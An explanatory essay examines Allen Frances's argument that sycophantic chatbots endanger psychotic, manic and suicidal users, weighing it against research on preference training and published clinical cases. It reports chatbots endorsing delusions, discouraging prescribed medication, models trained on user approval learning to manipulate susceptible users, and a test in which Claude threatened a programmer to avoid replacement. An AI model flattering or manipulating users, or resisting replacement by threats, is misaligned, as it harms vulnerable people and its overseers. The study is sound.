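# Allen Frances's argument that chatbot sycophancy endangers vulnerable users

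## Who Allen Frances is and what the argument says

Allen Frances is an American psychiatrist who argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT automatically agree with their users, and that this is dangerous for people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal. He has made the argument since August 2025 in articles, interviews and a magazine series for fellow clinicians. He blames companies' financial incentives, saying that agreement keeps people using chatbots, so companies have little reason to make them less agreeable.

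Frances is professor and chair emeritus of psychiatry at Duke University. He spent much of his career on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of psychiatric disorders and the criteria for diagnosing them. According to the publisher's notice for his forthcoming book, *The Clinician's Survival Guide to the Chatbot Revolution* (2026), he wrote the final version of the personality disorders section in the third edition, sat on the task force that revised that edition, and chaired the task force for the fourth, DSM-IV. He later became a critic of overdiagnosis. In a December 2025 video commentary, which Psychiatric Times (2025) summarised, he opposed a DSM-6, arguing that ever-wider diagnosis had diverted scarce resources from the severely mentally ill, who are also at the centre of his case against chatbots.

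The argument uses a few clinical terms. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its signs are hallucinations, disorganised thought and delusions, which are false beliefs held with conviction despite strong contrary evidence. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep, grandiose ideas and reckless acts. Suicidal thinking can occur without either. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside described it to Frances as a kind of tunnel vision in which death looks like the only relief. She said it may ease within days or even hours.

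Reality testing means checking a belief against evidence and other people's views, alone or with a clinician's help. Validation means telling people that their thoughts, feelings or actions make sense. Good therapists validate all the time, but they choose what to validate. Suppose a patient believes the neighbours are spying on her. "That sounds frightening" validates her feeling, "You are right to suspect them" validates her belief, and "Then confront them tonight" validates a plan. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or endorse the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The first reply is not sycophantic, but the other two are. Frances often calls all three "validation", so readers have to work out which he means from the context.

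### The argument in six steps

Frances has never set the argument out as a numbered chain. Put together from his texts, it runs as follows.

1. Companies profit from engagement, which means how much and how often people use a product. Screen time "determines company profitability and stock price", Frances wrote on 14 October 2025 with the psychiatrists Charles Reynolds and George Alexopoulos, in Psychiatric Times' *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025).
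2. Companies therefore build chatbots to hold attention. On 15 August 2025, in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), Frances and Luciana Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University, called engagement the "highest priority" in programming large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's replies.
3. This makes chatbots validate by reflex. To keep eyes on the screen, chatbots "compulsively validate" suicidal, psychotic and grandiose thoughts, Frances and a computer scientist wrote on 1 December 2025 in Psychiatric Times' *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025).
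4. People who are psychotic, manic or suicidal need reality testing. In the August report for Psychiatric Times, Frances and Ramos called chatbots "tragically incompetent" at giving it to the people who need it most.
5. Validation therefore makes these people worse. Frances (2025), in *Warning*, a *British Journal of Psychiatry* article of 20 August, held that chatbots can gravely exacerbate serious problems by validating thoughts and behaviours "however bizarre or dangerous".
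6. Companies will not fix this unprompted. "A safe product would require less engagement and sycophancy", Frances wrote on 18 November 2025 in his introduction to the Psychiatric Times interview with Whiteside, and he added that such a product would attract fewer users and earn much less.

Frances calls the result iatrogenic harm, the medical term for harm caused by a treatment or by whoever gives it. Using the term implies that the chatbot is in practice a clinician, whatever its maker intended, and so has a clinician's duty not to injure.

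Parts of Frances's argument can be wrong without undermining the rest. A chatbot that agrees with a deluded person is dangerous whatever made it agreeable, so his clinical claim holds even if he has misread the companies' motives. His forecast that companies will leave the problem alone is more open to doubt, since it holds only if sycophancy earns them money.

His support for that point is thin. For the sentence about the highest priority in programming, Frances and Ramos cite one source, a page on "referral engagement rate analysis" from a consultancy's guide to marketing metrics. Frances also gives several accounts of how attention turns into money. The October commentary in Psychiatric Times names advertising revenue. In the British Journal article, Frances wrote that companies offer free chatbots to collect training data and to hook users now to gain market share later. In *OpenAI Finally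 Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), also in Psychiatric Times, he observed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reached a value of about $500 billion without ever turning a profit. By "profit" he often means what investors expect, and investors, advertisers and paying subscribers may not all reward the same behaviour in a chatbot.

### How the argument changed between August 2025 and December 2026

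Frances came to the subject through a different worry, that chatbots might replace human therapists. In an interview of 1 December 2026, *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, he told the psychology writer David Webb that he had accepted an invitation to write about that question. After he had spent many hours on the piece, his granddaughter suggested giving a chatbot the same prompt. It produced a summary almost as good as his in seconds, and he was "intrigued and terrified".

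The British Journal article is mainly about replacement. Frances listed fourteen dangers of AI therapy in it, and the argument about validation is only part of one entry. The word "sycophancy" appears only in the title of a paper he cites. He also argued that chatbots harm severely ill patients because companies train them mostly on mild anxiety and depression, and chatbots cope badly with situations their training data do not cover. This problem is separate from sycophancy and would need a separate solution, since a chatbot that had learned to disagree might still fail to recognise mania.

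The report with Ramos came out five days before the British Journal article, which it cites as in press. Frances and Ramos put the causal argument first, moving within three sentences from the commercial value of engagement to "compulsive validation" to the failure of reality testing, and then catalogued the harms they had found. They also named "sycophancy" as what vulnerable people need protection from.

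On 15 August Frances and Ramos wrote that chatbot companies would correct themselves, if at all, only under public shaming, advocacy and, above all, the fear of class action lawsuits. Frances made much the same argument in Psychiatric Times on 26 August, after OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had been too agreeable. He did not trust the company, but he added that bad publicity had frightened it and that it might now do the right thing for the wrong reasons.

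By then the articles had become a weekly series called "AI Chatbots: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", which Frances (2025) introduced in a video of 11 September, *Stay Updated on AI Chatbots With a New Series From Allen Frances*. His October commentary with Reynolds and Alexopoulos focused its criticism on sycophancy. The three psychiatrists wrote that sycophancy is the more truthful name for what companies call "personalizing" a chatbot's responses.

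Two weeks later Frances published an interview with the software engineer Justin Angel, Psychiatric Times' *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (2025). Angel told him that models pick up flattery partly from the human writing they learn from and partly from training that penalises unhelpful answers. Neither cause requires anyone to want chatbots to flatter users. Frances nonetheless made his strongest accusation in Psychiatric Times' *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a commentary of 30 December, which says that sycophancy "is not a bug" and that companies deliberately built it in as the core feature. The commentary relies on press accounts of an update to ChatGPT earlier that year and does not address Angel's explanation.

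His view of what might make the companies change also hardened. In August 2025 he had put some faith in shaming them. On 21 April 2026, in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, he wrote that shaming does not work on companies without shame, that lobbyists had bought the politicians, and that lawsuits were the only hope. But at the end of the article he allowed that victories in court might revive public shaming, and might even lead companies to add safeguards voluntarily.

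The chatbot articles then stopped for a time. The latest one on his *Psychiatric Times* author page, *Allen Frances, MD*, is dated 5 May 2026. He returned to the subject in the December interview with Webb, where he kept his commercial explanation and added a clinical point, that only "a very fine line" separates a chatbot's helpful empathy from dangerous sycophancy. This makes the problem harder than the earlier texts suggest, because if the two are so close, a company cannot simply remove the sycophancy and keep the warmth.

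Frances also says in the interview that he now expects most therapy to become a hybrid, in which therapist and patient together write instructions for a chatbot that the patient uses between sessions. The forthcoming book develops this idea for clinicians. Its publisher, Guilford, plans to release the paperback on 22 December 2026 and describes it as a guide to turning chatbots into assistants, assessing patients' use of them and setting up guardrails.

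### Good for mild problems, dangerous for severe ones

Frances thinks highly of chatbots as therapists. In the British Journal article, he called them "credible, often excellent", and reported that every recent chatbot session he had reviewed was good and some were brilliant. He would have taken the chatbots for skilled and experienced clinicians if he had not known better. He listed eleven benefits, including low cost, constant availability and the relief of telling a secret without being judged. Several of these benefits come from the sycophancy he fears. He wrote that users feel understood and validated because chatbots "aim to please".

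Frances can concede that chatbots help some people because his argument is that the effect of encouragement depends on the patient. Someone who is anxious about a new job usually has a sound grip on reality, and encouragement helps them cope. But if someone in a psychotic episode tells a chatbot a false belief, the same encouragement strengthens it. Frances and Ramos wrote that chatbots should be "contraindicated" for suicidal patients, the term doctors use when a drug that suits most people is wrong for a particular patient. So satisfied users, or good average results among people with mild depression, are weak evidence that chatbots are safe for someone with mania.

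The line between the two groups is much less clear. The August report in Psychiatric Times counts conspiracy theorists, extremists, young people and older adults among the vulnerable, along with patients who have severe psychiatric illness. A Psychiatric Times article of 23 September 2025 advises against chatbot therapy or companionship for anyone under 18. Frances told Webb that people with chronic social isolation, addictive tendencies or dementia should also stay away from chatbot therapists until the chatbots are much safer. Together these groups are not a small minority, and Frances does not estimate their size. The mechanism also fits some of them poorly, since reality testing is a plausible answer to a delusion but it is harder to see how it would help with loneliness.

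The August report describes a man with no history of mental illness who came to believe, while talking with ChatGPT, that he was living in a simulated world. A general-purpose chatbot, one not built for therapy, receives no referral letter and has only the user's messages as information about them. Frances and Ramos wanted screening instruments to filter out the people most at risk, but screening at the start would miss anyone who became ill later.

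Frances acknowledged at the outset, in the British Journal, that his opinions and predictions rested mostly on "intuition and experience", because research on AI therapy was scarce and included only a few randomised trials. He and Ramos describe their report as anecdotal. They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025 for phrases such as "mental health harms from chatbots". Such a search can show that harms occur, but not how often or whether they outnumber the benefits. The report also names thirty products as if they all posed the same problem. Angel pointed out to Frances in Psychiatric Times that one of them, Woebot, uses replies that clinicians wrote in advance. A scripted program has little room to become sycophantic in the way that ChatGPT can.

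The later articles mostly omit this caution. By 1 December 2025, Frances and his co-author were writing in Psychiatric Times that every psychiatric assessment must now consider whether a chatbot had caused or worsened the symptoms. This is sensible advice to clinicians even on weak evidence, since asking a patient about chatbot use takes very little time. But the advice does not establish that chatbots commonly cause such symptoms.

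### What the sycophancy argument leaves out

Frances has many other complaints about chatbots, and he often mixes them with his argument about sycophancy. Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots*, the index page of his series, lists separate articles on privacy, romance with chatbots and the environmental harm of data centres. The British Journal article adds biased answers, covert marketing and the use of chatbots by dictators. Whether most of these complaints are true doesn't affect the claim about sycophancy. For example, a company could keep every conversation confidential and still sell a chatbot that endorses delusions.

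Chatbots sometimes produce confident falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations and which can overlap with sycophancy. Frances and his co-authors described hallucinations in Psychiatric Times as a "second fatal flaw" and blamed them on programming that puts fluency ahead of truth. A hallucination can occur when the user has expressed no opinion, as when a chatbot invents a reference, whereas a sycophantic answer follows the user's views. When a chatbot agrees with a patient that her neighbours are spies, the statement is false, but the danger to her comes from having her belief confirmed.

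Failing to notice danger is another separate problem. Frances repeatedly cites a chatbot that listed nearby bridges for someone who had just expressed suicidal thoughts. In the August report, he and Ramos presented this as a missed cue, and he described it to Webb as one of the "dumbest real-life mistakes". The chatbot answered the question without accounting for why the person was asking, but it didn't endorse anything. The case is good evidence that chatbots can be unsafe for suicidal people, but it does little to show that sycophancy is the reason.

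Frances also warns that chatbots may escape human control. His usual example is a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a programmer's secrets. That behaviour is close to the opposite of sycophancy, since the model was working against the people it was supposed to serve.

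## How the pursuit of engagement could make chatbots sycophantic

Frances, Reynolds and Alexopoulos put the commercial part of the argument most bluntly in their October 2025 Psychiatric Times commentary, which equates personalisation with sycophancy. They called the priority on engagement the companies' "original sin" and claimed, without citing a source, that maximising screen time is "the most fundamental goal of all chatbot programming".

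A chatbot could become sycophantic in at least three ways. Its maker could design it to flatter people so that they stay longer. The people who rate its answers during training could prefer agreeable ones, which would teach it to agree even if nobody intended that. Or it could copy flattery from the human writing it was trained on. Frances blames deliberate design, and Angel blames training and imitation. A company could remove sycophancy by changing its aims if Frances is right, but would have to do more if Angel is.

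### How often chatbots give way to users

In the British Journal article, Frances wrote that "stress tests" had shown chatbots encouraging people to "expand on their weird thoughts and enact impulsive behaviours". He cited one study for this, mostly by researchers at Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants of the time on four tasks. The assistants commented on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that the user claimed to like or dislike. They answered factual questions and were then asked "Are you sure?". They also answered questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and analysed poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet.

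All five assistants tended to defer to the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions when challenged, and a user's wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27%. The study is good evidence that assistants in 2023 deferred to users on facts and opinions. But none of its tasks involved a person with strange beliefs or an urge to do something rash, so it did not test the claim Frances cites it to support.

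Angel's figures have a similar problem. In his interview with Frances for Psychiatric Times, he put sycophancy rates at 15% to 40%, lower in mathematics than in art. His source is *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested how ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded when their answers in mathematics and medicine, but not art, were disputed. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58.19% of cases, well above Angel's range. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66%. Angel may have taken his range from these two figures, but the higher one counts improvements. The study gives some support to his broader point that sycophancy varies by subject, since the models changed right answers to wrong ones 1,719 times in medicine and 531 times in mathematics.

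Personal advice is closer to what worries Frances. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The team also wrote statements describing harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. Among the replies that took a side, 47% endorsed the act.

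Researchers at Meta, which has its own chatbot, have tested whether personalisation amounts to sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and counted how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points on average, while adding somebody else's profile made little difference. The user's profile raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

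The October commentary is right that personalisation feeds sycophancy, but models can be sycophantic without it. With no user profile, their rates already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Without profiles, the models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%). People with delusions would often be in the first group.

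### How preference training works

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests paired with good replies. Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly.

Raters first compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty keeps the chatbot from producing gibberish that scores well.

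Here is an example with invented numbers. A user states a false belief, and the original model is equally likely to agree or to correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds: ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is the strength of the penalty, the result of training is

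trained odds = original odds × exp(gap/β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.05), or about 58. Even odds become 58 to 1, so the model agrees with the false belief about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the correction. With β at 1, it would agree 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. A weak penalty amplifies a mild preference in either direction. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction, the model with β at 0.1 would almost never agree with the false belief.

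The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only once in a hundred times, the same training would bring it to about 37%. If it almost never agreed with a particular falsehood, training would have little effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training, and their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

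The example is simplified, since real models choose among many answers that also differ in accuracy, length and tone. The formula assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model that learns them perfectly and training that reaches the optimum. It also treats the raters' preference as a single number, but raters might mildly favour agreement in most comparisons and overwhelmingly reject it in a few. Shapira and colleagues show that those few can outweigh the rest.

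To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the same team took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. Publicly available reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers had a chatbot produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic about some things and less so about others.

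### Whether raters prefer agreement

The worked example depends on raters preferring agreement. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

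The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The model's apparent bias toward flattery may therefore be partly a bias against curt replies.

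Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the exercise on three sets of ratings. Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers. That is close to the invented 60% above. In Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries, it won about 52% of the time. These figures include many cases in which the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

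The results differ more sharply where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment recruited people for a study of diverse values. The two datasets also differ in content, so the difference may not be due to the raters alone, but it suggests that a company can reduce or worsen sycophancy through its choice of raters.

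Some developers now use a language model to rate answers, which can produce sycophancy even when no human rater favors it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used 20 such sets of instructions to train a small model. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% when the instructions promoted a value and 36.93% when they promoted its opposite. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. Still, it shows how developers could make a chatbot sycophantic when they only meant to make it kind.

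### Sycophancy that comes before the ratings

Angel's other explanation, imitation, gained support in November 2026. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested each copy for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and flattering people who asked for advice.

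Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after instruction tuning as in their final form. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, instruction tuning raised scores from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84%. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a stage that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. That stage seems unlikely to have been designed to hold users' attention.

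These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because average sycophancy may barely change if preference training raises it on some questions and lowers it on others. Yang and colleagues also caution that their models are small and that commercial ones may behave differently. More importantly, they note that chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote much of the text used for instruction tuning, so some of what looks like imitation may indirectly reflect raters' preferences.

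Yang and colleagues argue that developers bear more responsibility for sycophancy than the usual explanation based on users' preferences suggests, because developers choose the examples for instruction tuning. But carelessness about training data is a different accusation from designing a product to hook people, and it would call for a different remedy.

### Training on users' approval

Frances's account fits best when a company trains directly on its customers' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to win approval from simulated users, in settings that included giving advice. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take a "small hit of meth".

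In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which Williams and colleagues call highly unrealistic. They then made only 2% of the users susceptible, and the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Frances fears a similar outcome, in which a chatbot seems excellent to most people but is dangerous to a few. A company looking at average satisfaction could then see nothing wrong.

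Frances cites this study in the British Journal, but to support a warning that chatbots will sell products to patients. A forensic psychiatry editorial, *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), uses it more directly but overstates it, saying the experiment found that "social chatbots" turned to manipulation to promote engagement. The users were simulated, and the models were trained to win approval rather than to prolong conversations. It is often unknown whether a given product learns from its users in this way. Discussing a widely reported case involving one chatbot platform, Williams and colleagues noted that nobody outside the company knew whether it trained on user feedback.

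OpenAI has disclosed one such case in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first account, published the next day, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation as consistent with their theory.

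The second account, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It conceded that the update had flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's tests did not measure sycophancy, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

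In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of the model on users, and that people given the winning version were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that this version was too sycophantic, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures. The reporters also described an internal memo from October 2025 that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

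Frances later based his charge of deliberate design on this update, but the episode supports only a weaker claim. Nobody has shown that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people, and it withdrew the update within days. But a company can make a chatbot sycophantic by pursuing engagement, even if it doesn't intend to. If it tests several versions and keeps the one that users return to, it will tend to keep a sycophantic version if users like being agreed with. This is true whether the flattery first came from ratings or from imitation.

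### Whether sycophancy pays

Users do seem to like sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants read a chatbot's advice about an invented conflict, and in the other they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. In both experiments, people given the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

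Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Their evidence supports this only partly, because they asked people whether they would return but did not track whether they did. Someone who enjoys one flattering conversation might tire of the flattery after several more. The *Times* report about daily return is the best public evidence that sycophancy drives engagement in actual use, but it concerns only one company and one update.

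OpenAI denies that it pursues screen time. In *What We're Optimizing ChatGPT For* (August 2025), it said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people get what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This statement answers the October commentary's claim about screen time, but daily return is also a form of engagement, and the one that sycophancy appears to increase.

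Maximizing screen time is also a poor description of chatbot companies' motive, given how they make money. They sell monthly subscriptions and charge businesses for access to their models. A subscriber who talks to a chatbot all night pays no more than one who asks a single question, and costs the company more in computing. The company profits if the subscriber renews. Free users bring in no money directly unless they see advertising or later decide to pay.

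Advertising changes this, because each further conversation is a chance to show another advertisement. When Frances and his co-authors wrote in October 2025 that chatbots work to increase advertising revenue, ChatGPT carried no advertisements. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026, for free users and subscribers to its cheapest paid plan, and said it still did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of advertising. The commentary was therefore wrong about how ChatGPT made money at the time, but its description now fits the free version better.

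## What validation does to people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal

Frances claims that validation makes people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal worse. The harm could differ by condition. In psychosis, a chatbot that agrees with the user can confirm a delusion and add detail to it. In mania, it can endorse grandiose plans and keep a sleepless person busy all night. In a suicidal crisis, it can make hopelessness look like an accurate view of the future.

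### How agreement feeds a delusion

People often test an odd idea by mentioning it to others and seeing whether they doubt it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite cognitive models of psychosis in which such an idea is more likely to harden into a delusion if it meets uncritical agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A woman thinks there is a one in ten chance that her colleagues are plotting against her, or odds of 1 to 9. She asks a friend, who is three times as likely to agree if the plot is real than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the friend's agreement triples her odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. A chatbot that agrees with everything would have agreed either way, so its agreement shouldn't change her odds. But if she trusts it as much as the friend and treats five agreements as independent evidence, her original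 odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96%.

This process does not require faulty reasoning. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model in which sycophancy can make even a perfectly rational user confident of something outlandish. They note that sycophantic chatbots often invent evidence that supports the user's view.

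People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence and are often isolated, which makes them more vulnerable to validation, according to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The paper describes a similar loop between a user and a chatbot. The user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes back with more certainty. Because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, the stronger message pushes the next reply further in the same direction. The user may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who might have objected.

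To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hold 300 conversations. In each, one copy played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and the other played a chatbot in one of six styles, including paranoia-reinforcing and inquisitive. Another copy rated each message for paranoia. The more paranoid a message from either side, the more paranoid the other side's reply tended to be. This feedback loop can therefore occur in text conversations, but no human took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

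A published case resembles the loop but may have had other causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him. She kept pressing it through a sleepless night, and it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

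She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had begun using the chatbot after 36 hours without sleep, and either could have contributed. She relapsed three months later, when she was off her antipsychotic medication, back on the stimulant and short of sleep again. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her relapse with a less compliant model suggests that sycophancy was at most one cause among several.

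### Whether "challenge" is the right word

In their August 2025 report for Psychiatric Times, Frances and Ramos complained that chatbots validate delusional beliefs rather than challenge them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his landlord is listening through the smoke alarm, because its light blinks whenever he speaks. The chatbot could endorse the delusion by replying, "Trust your instincts, and keep a record of every blink." It could contradict him by replying, "That is false. Nobody is listening to you." Or it could reply, "Feeling watched at home must be frightening. I don't see evidence that the light means someone is listening. Many alarms blink to show that they have power. Does it also blink when you're silent? Is there someone you trust who could look at it with you?"

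Endorsing the belief gives him a task that will produce more "evidence" for it. Contradicting it is accurate but unlikely to work, since a delusion by definition persists despite contrary evidence. He may also decide that the chatbot is on the landlord's side. The last reply takes his fear seriously without accepting the belief, and brings in another person.

Clinical guidance favours that approach. England's national guideline on psychosis and schizophrenia recommends cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients re-evaluate the beliefs behind their symptoms. A commentary on chatbots, *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, describes a safer reply as one that acknowledges distress, offers other explanations, avoids endorsing the belief and encourages the person to seek human help. "Examine" and Frances's usual term, "reality testing", are therefore better than "challenge". Merely training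 a chatbot to disagree would not meet this standard. Users can also get around a chatbot's disagreement more easily than a therapist's because, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, they can give the chatbot new instructions or start a new conversation.

### Mania and sleeplessness

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of a manic man's conversation with ChatGPT. He had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he believed his brain had been perfected. The chatbot told him he had "a billion-pound brain" and suggested ways to promote his revelations. When he reported insomnia, it replied, "You're just glowing from the inside out."

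The chatbot did restrain him at times, advising him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. They have better evidence that it interfered with treatment. The chatbot discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that hospital doctors had prescribed, and he refused it at first, saying that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

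In mania, a chatbot's constant availability is a risk as well as its agreement. The man later wrote that the conversation was "never-ending because the computer can always reply". Even a blunt chatbot could keep a manic person awake at four in the morning, so making chatbots less sycophantic would not remove this danger.

### Suicidal thinking

Whiteside told Frances in Psychiatric Times that people in a suicidal crisis struggle to feel hope, solve problems or remember how they coped before. If someone in that state writes that nothing will ever improve, a chatbot that agrees deprives them of an outside view when they cannot supply one themselves.

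Hopelessness, however, is usually a prediction rather than a delusion, and some of what lies behind it, such as a bereavement or a debt, may be real. Disputing the facts may therefore not help. Whiteside wanted chatbots to help the person through the next ten minutes, repeat that they are machines and connect the person with a human crisis service. A chatbot can do all of this while acknowledging the person's pain. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, but that indulging fantasies about suicide may make things worse.

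Whiteside also warned about scripts, shared online, that tell a chatbot to act as the user's therapist and never refer them to a professional. A chatbot that follows such a script could cut someone off from help even if it never endorses their hopeless thoughts.

### The cases that Frances and Ramos collected

Frances and Ramos got their evidence for these dangers by searching databases and news media only for harms. They do not state in their Psychiatric Times report how many cases they found or how they chose among them, and eight of the report's forty references are to one website, Futurism.

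The list of chatbots they reviewed is also unreliable. It includes BetterHelp, Talkspace and Amwell, which connect clients with human clinicians, and 7 Cups, known for its volunteer listeners. A shorter version, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), cites "approximately 30 chatbots" instead of listing them.

The cases involve several mechanisms, and sycophancy explains only some of them.

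| What the chatbot did | Examples from the survey | Does sycophancy explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a belief or plan | Agreed that a man was under government surveillance; confirmed that a user was the "chosen one"; encouraged a user who spoke of killing the Queen | Yes |
| Missed a warning sign | Gave practical information to someone who had just expressed suicidal thoughts | Not by itself |
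| Produced hostile text | Told a student to "please die" | No |
| Played a harmful character | Posed as a weight-loss coach while promoting anorexia; taught minors to conceal self-harm | No, the character's design does |
| Made sexual advances | Harassed users of Replika, a companion app | No, the advances were unwanted |

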